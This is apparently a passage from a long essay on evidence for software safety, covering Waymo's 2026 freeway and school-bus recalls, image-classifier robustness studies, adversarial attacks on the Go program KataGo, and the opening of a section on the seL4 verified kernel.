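The 90% is also a judgement. The seasonal percentages only make it plausible, because they compare conditions that somebody already regards as adverse. If the car's weakness is roadworks and there are more of them in summer, summer could be the more dangerous season despite its better weather. *CUBICS* (2026) instead gives each situation its own failure probability. This shows where the record is thin, which a single overall rate would hide, but someone still has to think of the situation first.

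### What the logs leave out

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a weakness in the records. A log may record that a car's safety monitor failed without recording how. The monitor either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes, so it can fail by letting a dangerous plan through or by intervening needlessly.

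While the record is clean, the monitor needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log records the type of mistake. After a single failure, the difference can be enormous. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Regaining 95% confidence seems to take about ten billion further clean decisions if the log leaves out the type of mistake, and roughly ten trillion if it includes it. (The scale is unrealistic because their target is very strict.) The engineer may have believed that a good monitor would almost never make that particular kind of mistake, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. She can't draw that conclusion from a log that only counts failures. With weaker prior beliefs about the two types, no amount of further clean operation restores her confidence.

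Another assumption is that one decision's outcome is independent of the last. If there is any doubt about this, worst-case confidence first rises as clean decisions accumulate, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. This is because a faulty monitor can produce a very long clean run if easy conditions tend to persist. For example, a car that can't handle rain could build up a clean record during months of dry weather.

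### Permission for the next stage

A developer can make only a limited claim from this evidence, and has to renew it. If 90% prior confidence was justified and the next stage resembles the last, there is at least a 94% chance of no mishap over a distance five times the mileage so far. After an update or a move to a new city, the developer needs a new argument before using the old record again. Bishop and colleagues call this a "more modest goal" than certifying a vehicle type for its whole life, and think others can check it properly because it is modest.

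Both the prior confidence and the case that the next stage is similar have to come from outside the driving record. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* bases prior confidence on validation and engineering rigour, supported by a good safety culture and feedback after release. Showing that the next stage is similar requires knowing which features of a road matter to this particular car. With a learned driving system, engineers may not know whether a wet road at noon is harder for the car than a dry one at dusk, or whether either is harder than a lane full of traffic cones.

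## Waymo: a strong safety record and repeated entry into closed freeway lanes

Traffic cones were a problem for Waymo, whose cars drove into closed freeway ramps and lanes at least 24 times in 2026. By the middle of that year, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

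### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Waymo's count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

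Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because human crash rates vary widely by place (6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, 1.95 in Phoenix). It then raises the human rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the adjustment to crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction for those is also 82%.

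Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts against the reports it must file with the federal government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results could be right, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash.

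The comparison doesn't adjust for higher crash rates late at night, because Waymo has no human mileage data by time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Deaths alone are too rare for a reliable comparison. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a large difference could be luck. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries. It had about three crashes in that combined category, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, Waymo's true average over that distance is unlikely to be above nine, so the difference is convincing.

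Freeways are the largest omission from Waymo's comparison. Waymo describes its freeway mileage as limited, without giving a figure, and is comparing only surface streets until it has enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. It began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

### Thirteen entries, then eleven more

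Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard. It recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver and estimated that all of them had the defect.

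| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and began returning on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving throughout the US |

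The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, prioritized them over other freeway hazards, and slowed a car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

The 6 November update aimed more narrowly to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In effect, Waymo was shrinking the operating domain. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

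On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the department cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The cars stay off freeways until it has one.

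The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo knew of no collision or injury from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. Some of the year's incidents were still frightening. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said he had thought he was going to die when his car sped through a construction zone in May with police behind it.

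### Why the average barely moves

A car that drives into a closed lane and hurts nobody adds nothing to the injury count. Even injuries would hardly have changed the result. Suppose that all 13 spring entries had caused an injury crash and that Waymo had included them in its comparison. The reduction would have been

$$1-\frac{183+13}{1024}\approx 0.81,$$

or 81% instead of 82%. The average claim is therefore safe from anything that happened in those lanes. For the same reason, it is almost no evidence about what a car will do there.

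The lack of injuries is some evidence about how safely the cars drive in closed lanes, since they may still have been able to detect and avoid people and equipment there. But 11 entries are too few to rule out a risk of injury as high as one in five per entry.

The cars' failure rate at closures is also hard to estimate, because the 24 entries are only the failures, and a rate also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The rate would be one in 1,000 if they met 24,000 closures, but a terrible one in ten if they met 240. The injury record would look the same in either case.

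Waymo argues, conversely, that its crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people meet over a lifetime of driving. This argument works for situations that are common and often end in a crash. A fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly meets pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights, and if it handled these badly, it would have injured more people. The argument doesn't work for closed freeway lanes, because they are rare in the record and, as far as anyone has reported, Waymo's cars left them without hurting anybody.

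The cars also share faults, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did, and seven of them made the same mistake on 18 May. The per-mile average would be the same if seven cars had made unrelated mistakes around the city, but seven cars driving through one work site are a greater danger to the crew.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed another shared weakness. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a stop where drivers take turns. Many halted instead, and so many needed help at once that the remote staff couldn't keep up. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. One car blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes. Remote help is a good safeguard when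 one car gets stuck, but a much weaker one when the same condition affects hundreds at once. A count of injury crashes would include hardly any of these problems.

### School buses and a repair that didn't hold

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

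The update created the fault, so the earlier record could not have revealed it. Neither part was new or obviously dangerous by itself. The freeway fault may have been similar, since Waymo said one cause was that the software prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone.

Waymo noticed the first school-bus incident through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November it installed a correction that had passed its validation tests. There had been no collisions. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had assured it of a fix. Some of those cars may not have received the correction yet, but that can't explain a violation in January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety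 Board is investigating, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the date Waymo gave for deploying it.

The later violations may have had a different cause, since Waymo may have fixed the error it found and left others that also send a car past a school bus. A test that the old error is gone is therefore limited evidence that the cars now stop for school buses. Supporting that broader claim takes evidence from many kinds of encounter. Waymo also says that its updated cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who often break the same law. That could be true, because a list of violations doesn't give a rate without the number of buses encountered.

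The freeway repairs raise the same problem. Reported entries into closed lanes resumed on 1 October, about 14 weeks after the cars began returning to freeways, and eight cars entered closed lanes over the next five weeks. Suppose an engineer had initially put the chance that the June update removed the fault at 50%, and no car entered a closed lane in the first 14 weeks. By the formula for staged release, she could then have been at least 83% confident that the next 14 weeks would also pass without an entry, if the driving stayed the same. But the driving probably changed, because Waymo enlarged its California service area in August.

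### Keeping the cars away from the problem

If engineers can't yet repair a fault, they can keep the system out of the conditions that trigger it. NHTSA's definition of the operating domain is broad enough to allow this, covering time of day, the environment, and the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. Waymo had used the same approach with flooded roads in the spring. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

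Restricting where the cars drive works only as well as Waymo or the car can tell where the restriction applies. Freeways are on the map, so Waymo can keep its cars off them by never planning a route along one. A lane closure may last only a few hours. To avoid it, a car needs either advance notice or the ability to recognise the cones, and one of the software's failures was in recognising construction zones. A ban on entering closed lanes is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a ban on freeways, even though it looks more precise.

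The cruder limit makes trips longer, so some passengers will choose a human driver instead. If Waymo's comparison is right, every million miles driven on surface streets by humans instead of its cars would result in about three more injury crashes. Nobody can do the same calculation for freeways until Waymo has a freeway comparison.

### How much the recalls should count against the record

Waymo told reporters that the November recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology as it moves into more complex driving. That description has some merit, because Waymo found the first school-bus incident itself and can update every car within weeks, while no correction ever reaches all human drivers at once. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found from federal data that the crash rate per million miles is falling. A city deciding whether to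 allow these cars on its streets has good reason to weigh the injury record more heavily than the recalls.

The recalls are more damaging to the claim that Waymo finds and fixes faults in use. Waymo usually found the faults within weeks, but its cars entered closed lanes again after the changes made in April, June and early November, and they drove past stopped school buses after a correction that had passed its tests. On this evidence, a software fix deserves little credit until the cars have met the same condition many times without failing. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own estimate that all 3,871 cars had the defect.

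### What a driverless car has to show for approval

Approval rules differ in how directly they address a condition like a closed lane. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, gives road construction as an example of an unplanned event in which the car must prompt its driver to take over, which an empty robotaxi can't do. UN negotiators have since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving that relies on a safety case, audits and monitoring in service. Whether closed lanes are addressed under that regulation depends largely on whether the manufacturer includes them in its safety case.

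Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison, which uses all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences. A car that drives past a closure sign or a stopped school bus could therefore fail to meet the standard without hurting anyone, if the regulator assesses those situations separately rather than averaging them with the rest of its driving.

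In California, the DMV approves the operating domain, and the California Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger safety plan. In November 2025 the DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the matching passenger safety plan in August 2026, two months after the first freeway recall and three months before the ban.

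The California DMV also tightened its rules in 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists stricter criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and broader reporting. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, so the cars don't have to detect the emergency themselves.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. More miles without incident on city streets won't meet that requirement. The DMV imposed it about a year after Waymo began carrying passengers on the state's freeways.

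## Image classifiers and a Go program: what good scores predicted about unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are cheap to train and test, so researchers can compare the scores of many classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Nobody can build a thousand versions of Waymo's software and send each one through both city streets and freeway roadworks. The classifier experiments give some support to relying on good scores. Experiments on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, show how badly that reliance can fail once an opponent looks for a weakness.

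### Better on familiar images, better on new ones

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on images from the same source as the training images and on images from elsewhere. The models ranged from old statistical methods to modern neural networks and varied in size, training time and amount of training data.

They rescaled both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the function that turns a bridge's failure probability into a reliability index. On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%. For many pairs of image sets, the models then fell close to a straight line:

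$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})\approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})+c.$$

The last column below gives $R^2$, the share of the variation among models that the line accounts for.

| Familiar images | New images | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | A second set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs in a thousand categories | A second set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
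| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Photographs from cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | The same | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell on the new images, but the models ranked in roughly the same order. Where accuracy on new images rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, someone choosing between two models can take the one with the better ordinary score. Miller and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a similar relationship for similar changes in the images.

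An ordinary score doesn't give $m$ and $c$, however. To find them, someone has to test several models on new images with correct labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to avoid the labelling by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other, which requires only the images. It reports that where accuracies lie on a line, these agreement rates do too, with nearly the same slope.

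The pattern did not hold for some shifts. In one task, models had to spot tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, but in advance that difference looks no more drastic than several years' change in satellite images.

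Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added equally strong, independent noise to every part of the CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relationship can reverse, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on new data. This can happen when the training data contains both errors and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. A model can use those features to fit the errors, and it then makes mistakes when the features change.

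### Why a random shift is kinder than a chosen one

Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the line must appear. Each picture is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the two categories form clouds of points with spread $\sigma$ on opposite sides of the origin. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$. It also moves the two centres in opposite directions, by a distance $\beta$ along a line $\Delta$. For a classifier that weighs the dimensions by $\theta$, the accuracies satisfy

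$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta).$$

The first term is the line, and the second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the cosine of the angle between them is close to zero, typically about 0.003 with 100,000 dimensions.

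If a classifier has 95% accuracy on familiar data, with $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$ and $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)=2$, a shift in a random direction lowers its accuracy to about 87.5%, give or take roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who knows the classifier can instead choose a direction that makes the cosine −1. A shift of the same size then lowers accuracy to about 20%.

Real photographs are much messier than this, but the calculation shows that the prediction requires new conditions that don't depend on the particular model's weaknesses. Natural changes such as a new camera or a later year often come close to meeting that requirement, but a deliberate attack doesn't. Researchers already knew in 2021 that adversarial examples, which are made with small changes chosen to fool a classifier, did not follow the line.

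### Fifty models that differed only by chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that models with the same test score often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so a good score doesn't always determine behaviour elsewhere. A training method is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but follow different rules. Which rule a model follows then depends on incidental choices in training.

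Their simplest example is an epidemic. If each infected person passes on the disease at rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days, early case numbers grow at the rate

$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

Forecasters can use early data to estimate the difference between the transmission rate $\beta$ and the recovery rate, but not the two rates themselves. An infectious period of 5 days with $\beta=0.4$ gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a period of 20 days with $\beta=0.25$. In the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. A forecaster could therefore fit the first weeks perfectly and still be unable to tell which peak to expect.

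D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard neural network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also took a larger network, BiT, already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times with different random starts.

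They first checked that the copies did equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Then they tested them on pictures artificially damaged at the most severe setting, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation among copies in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
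|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary pictures did little to predict which copies would do best on damaged ones, and a copy that did well with one kind of damage didn't reliably do well with another.

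These results are compatible with the straight lines. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas these copies were almost equal, so the line would predict hardly any difference between them. The variation between copies is also small compared with the overall loss. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and a lucky seed reduced that loss by only a few points.

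However, two copies of ResNet-50 with nearly the same total score on ObjectNet gave different answers on 51% of its pictures, compared with 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The score is much less useful for predicting the result on one particular photograph than for predicting the total.

The problem also affected a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, and chance would not easily explain the difference. Two versions had about equally reliable confidence on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different reliability on the fifth.

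Goodman's "grue" puzzle has the same structure, since the emeralds examined so far fit two rules that make different predictions about later ones. People reject "grue" at once, but a training method won't reliably do so unless its designers build in a preference for the ordinary rule or supply data that separate the two. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour a use requires. Some of their equally accurate models did well on the stress tests, so requiring that behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

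More varied data may not help when a misleading rule is the best one for the training data. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mark, and one classifier for skin cancer relied heavily on the ink. The ink was good evidence in the training pictures because a doctor had already judged the mark suspicious, but it would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor saw the patient.

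### Steinhardt's case for extrapolating

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt was more hopeful, arguing that empirical findings about neural networks generalise surprisingly far, even across changes that give the networks new abilities. Researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013, for instance, and networks have remained vulnerable to them through several changes in design and training. Around 2016, researchers also found that networks first trained on other data needed fewer examples to learn a new task. Years later, large models could learn some tasks from a handful of examples.

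He also pointed to the phage group, mid-twentieth-century scientists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Their work helped to found molecular biology, although many colleagues had thought the viruses too simple to teach them much about complex organisms. A reader objected that these scientists already knew a good deal about the larger organisms they hoped to explain. By contrast, an alien who had only seen bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

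Steinhardt's reply to a similar objection fits Norton's account of induction. A finding carries over to new cases because of some mechanism, such as shared ancestry in biology, though people often recognise the mechanism only afterwards. This is a good reason to look for patterns, but a weaker reason to trust a particular pattern before anyone knows the mechanism.

He argued separately that, in a situation its training didn't settle, a single network would score about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly what its designers intended). He expected it to choose from a fairly small range of plausible responses if its training data were diverse and its ordinary accuracy was high, at around 97% or more on a two-way choice. A network trained on American street signs might ignore the words on a French one, or read them as a similar American sign, but it wouldn't do something bizarre.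 If the range is that small, a little extra evidence should be enough to pick out the right response.

The 8 is a personal estimate, and the evidence from classifiers is mixed. The copies in the ResNet-50 experiment learned different rules, but all of them did better on bright pictures than on pixelated ones, so their behavior wasn't entirely due to chance. His prediction about extra evidence is easier to test. KataGo plays Go extremely well, and its developer gave it many examples of a situation it had been getting wrong.

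### How researchers beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

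KataGo's record against ordinary opponents is excellent. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo has since had far more training. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the strongest human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match, but he was given a two-stone handicap and a time advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he needed these advantages because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

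Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, first weak early versions, then stronger ones, then versions with more search. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they didn't use its weights. When the attacking program searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

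The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked this by stopping KataGo from passing while the result could still change, then trained a new attacker. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

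With KataGo playing without search, the ring attack won all 1,048 games against the protected version. Against the original version, it won 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 36 of 50 games.

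The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly misevaluates the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method by studying the game records and then used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way.

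This weakness hadn't shown up in KataGo's record, although professionals had used the program since 2019. Its developer had noticed that other Go programs judged ring-shaped groups badly, but nobody is known to have used that to win games. Self-play didn't expose the weakness either, because KataGo's opponent had the same blind spot and rarely tried to build or capture rings, much as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 shared a fault that neither could correct. Each side in self-play benefits from finding the other's mistakes, and in an idealised form this leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training fell short of that.

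### Three defences and a later one

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

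Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was this extra practice, of which KataGo had by then received more than twice as much. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. The third was a different type of network.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
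|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | A different ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | The "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice including the new attacks, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | An attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
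| A different type of network | A ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker succeeded only when KataGo searched relatively little, whereas the original ring attack had beaten the original KataGo almost every time at 4,096 visits. But every defended version still often lost to some new attack, and most of these attacks used rings. People can handle the new rings about as easily as the old ones.

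The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two out of three games against professionals. It lost 2.5% of its games to the original ring attack, which had never trained against it, and 78% after the attacker had further training. The convolutional design is therefore not the sole cause, though a much larger transformer might do better.

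KataGo's developer thinks "ring" covers an enormous variety of positions. Rings differ in size, in the state of the stones inside and outside, and in how many empty points each group touches. Few of them come up in self-play, so the network learns them poorly, and an attacker that finds one winning kind has no reason to look for the rest. This may also explain why the extra practice helped less than hoped. The network may treat what people see as one simple situation as thousands of loosely related ones, so a little evidence would teach it to handle only a few of them. If so, KataGo is a serious counterexample to the hope that a proficient network needs only a small correction.

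The gift attack, which didn't use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones and expect to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. The same shape often occurs in normal games, where the rule usually makes no difference. The developer found that changing the rule didn't change the network's output in these positions. As with the repeated waypoint name in the NATS failure, a familiar pattern caused a failure only when combined with another fact.

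A later design did better, though in an easier test. In the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They trained this network and a conventional one on a million human games, then played each against the original ring attacker from 24 openings that already contained rings. Over 720 games, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against the conventional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also judged more accurately which stones would survive.

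These results show that network design can matter, even though switching to a pure vision transformer had not solved the problem. But Ju and colleagues used an attacker trained against KataGo rather than against their own network. KataGo's first defence had also passed that kind of test, then failed when the attacker had a chance to adapt.

### Average performance and the worst input

KataGo can have a superb record despite a serious weakness because dangerous rings of stones are rare in ordinary games and barely affect its average results. Against an opponent who can produce one in every game, it can lose almost every time.

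A good ordinary score is therefore reasonable evidence about average performance under a natural shift, if the two have been related in other models for shifts of that kind. It is poor evidence about the worst input, and even poorer when someone is searching for that input, because they will keep using it once they find it. Finding the ring attack took a great deal of computing, but afterwards a person could learn it from game records and win.

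Most of the earlier cases involved no such opponent. Nobody chose the waypoint names to stop the NATS program, and road crews don't arrange cones to confuse Waymo's software. The frequency of a dangerous condition is a meaningful quantity for those systems, even if it is hard to measure and may change. But when criminals have a reason to attack a program, how often the condition occurred in the past provides very little evidence of how often it will occur in the future.

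Researchers can search for weaknesses before an attacker does. A thorough search that finds nothing is better evidence than another million ordinary successes, though its strength depends on the quality of the search. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of KataGo looked unusually strong because the attackers trained against them did badly. The final attacker then beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. A mathematical certificate would cover every input in the set it applied to, including those no search had found.

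Searching for attacks also takes the defender a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate many different attacks with less computing, training against a varied population of opponents, or updating a program while someone is trying to exploit it. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo secure. Go is a favourable place to try this because its rules are exact and an attacker can only make legal moves.

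## Verified software: what the proofs covered and where faults remained

Researchers attacking KataGo cannot try every position an opponent might create, but a proof about a conventional program can cover every input, because the program is a fixed text in a language whose rules can be written down exactly. Researchers have tried hard to break several verified programs, and their results supply some of the data on failed proofs that Littlewood and Strigini found missing in 2011.

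### A kernel with a proof

The best-known of these programs is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what a specification requires. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

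The proof links three increasingly detailed descriptions of the kernel. For example, the abstract specification requires only that the scheduler, which decides which task runs next, pick a task that is ready to run or leave the processor idle. The second description specifies that the scheduler searches the tasks in order of priority. The third is the C code itself, with its pointers and lists in memory.

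Let $\sigma$ be a state of the specification, $s$ a state of the code, and $R(\sigma,s)$ the statement that the two match. In essence, Klein and colleagues proved that whenever the code moves from $s$ to $s'$, the specification allows a move that keeps them matched:

$$R(\sigma,s)\;\wedge\;(s\rightarrow s')\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\,\sigma'\,\bigl[(\sigma\rightarrow\sigma')\;\wedge\;R(\sigma',s')\bigr].$$

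Klein and colleagues first proved that if the kernel's specification and its detailed description match at the start, they match after every step the kernel takes. They then proved the same for the detailed description and the code. Together, the two results link the code to the specification.

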